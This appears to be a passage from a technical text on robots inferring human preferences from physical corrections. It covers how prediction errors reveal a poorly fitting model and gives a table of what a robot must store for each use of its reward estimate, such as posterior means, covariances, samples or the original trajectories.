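A robot that records its prediction errors can notice when its model fits the corrections poorly. In the laptop example, the average squared size of the corrections is 0.78, while the fitted model predicts 0.34. The relevance estimates in an earlier section apply a similar check to single pushes. Large errors do not identify the missing feature, however. Ngui and colleagues point out that some preferences concern relations between objects, so no movement of the robot can express them. Drawing more samples from the posterior would not help in such a case.

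### What to store for each use

If the list of features might change later, the robot should also keep the recorded trajectories and scenes, because it cannot compute a new feature's counts from θ̂ and P.

| Use of the estimate | What the robot must store |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward, with no further learning | Posterior mean, or the MAP estimate if the posterior is symmetric with one peak |
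| Follow preferences that keep changing | Current estimate and a suitable constant gain |
| Learn stable preferences from many corrections | Mean and covariance, or a count of corrections if there is one weight and each is equally informative |
| Choose the next question or environment | Mean and covariance, or samples if there are several peaks |
| Bound a plan's reward or avoid untested features | Mean and an accurate covariance, or samples if the posterior is far from Gaussian |
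| Keep rival explanations apart | Samples, or a list of hypotheses with their probabilities |
| Notice that no hypothesis fits | Prediction errors for past corrections |
| Add a feature and learn again | Original and corrected trajectories, with the scenes in which they occurred |
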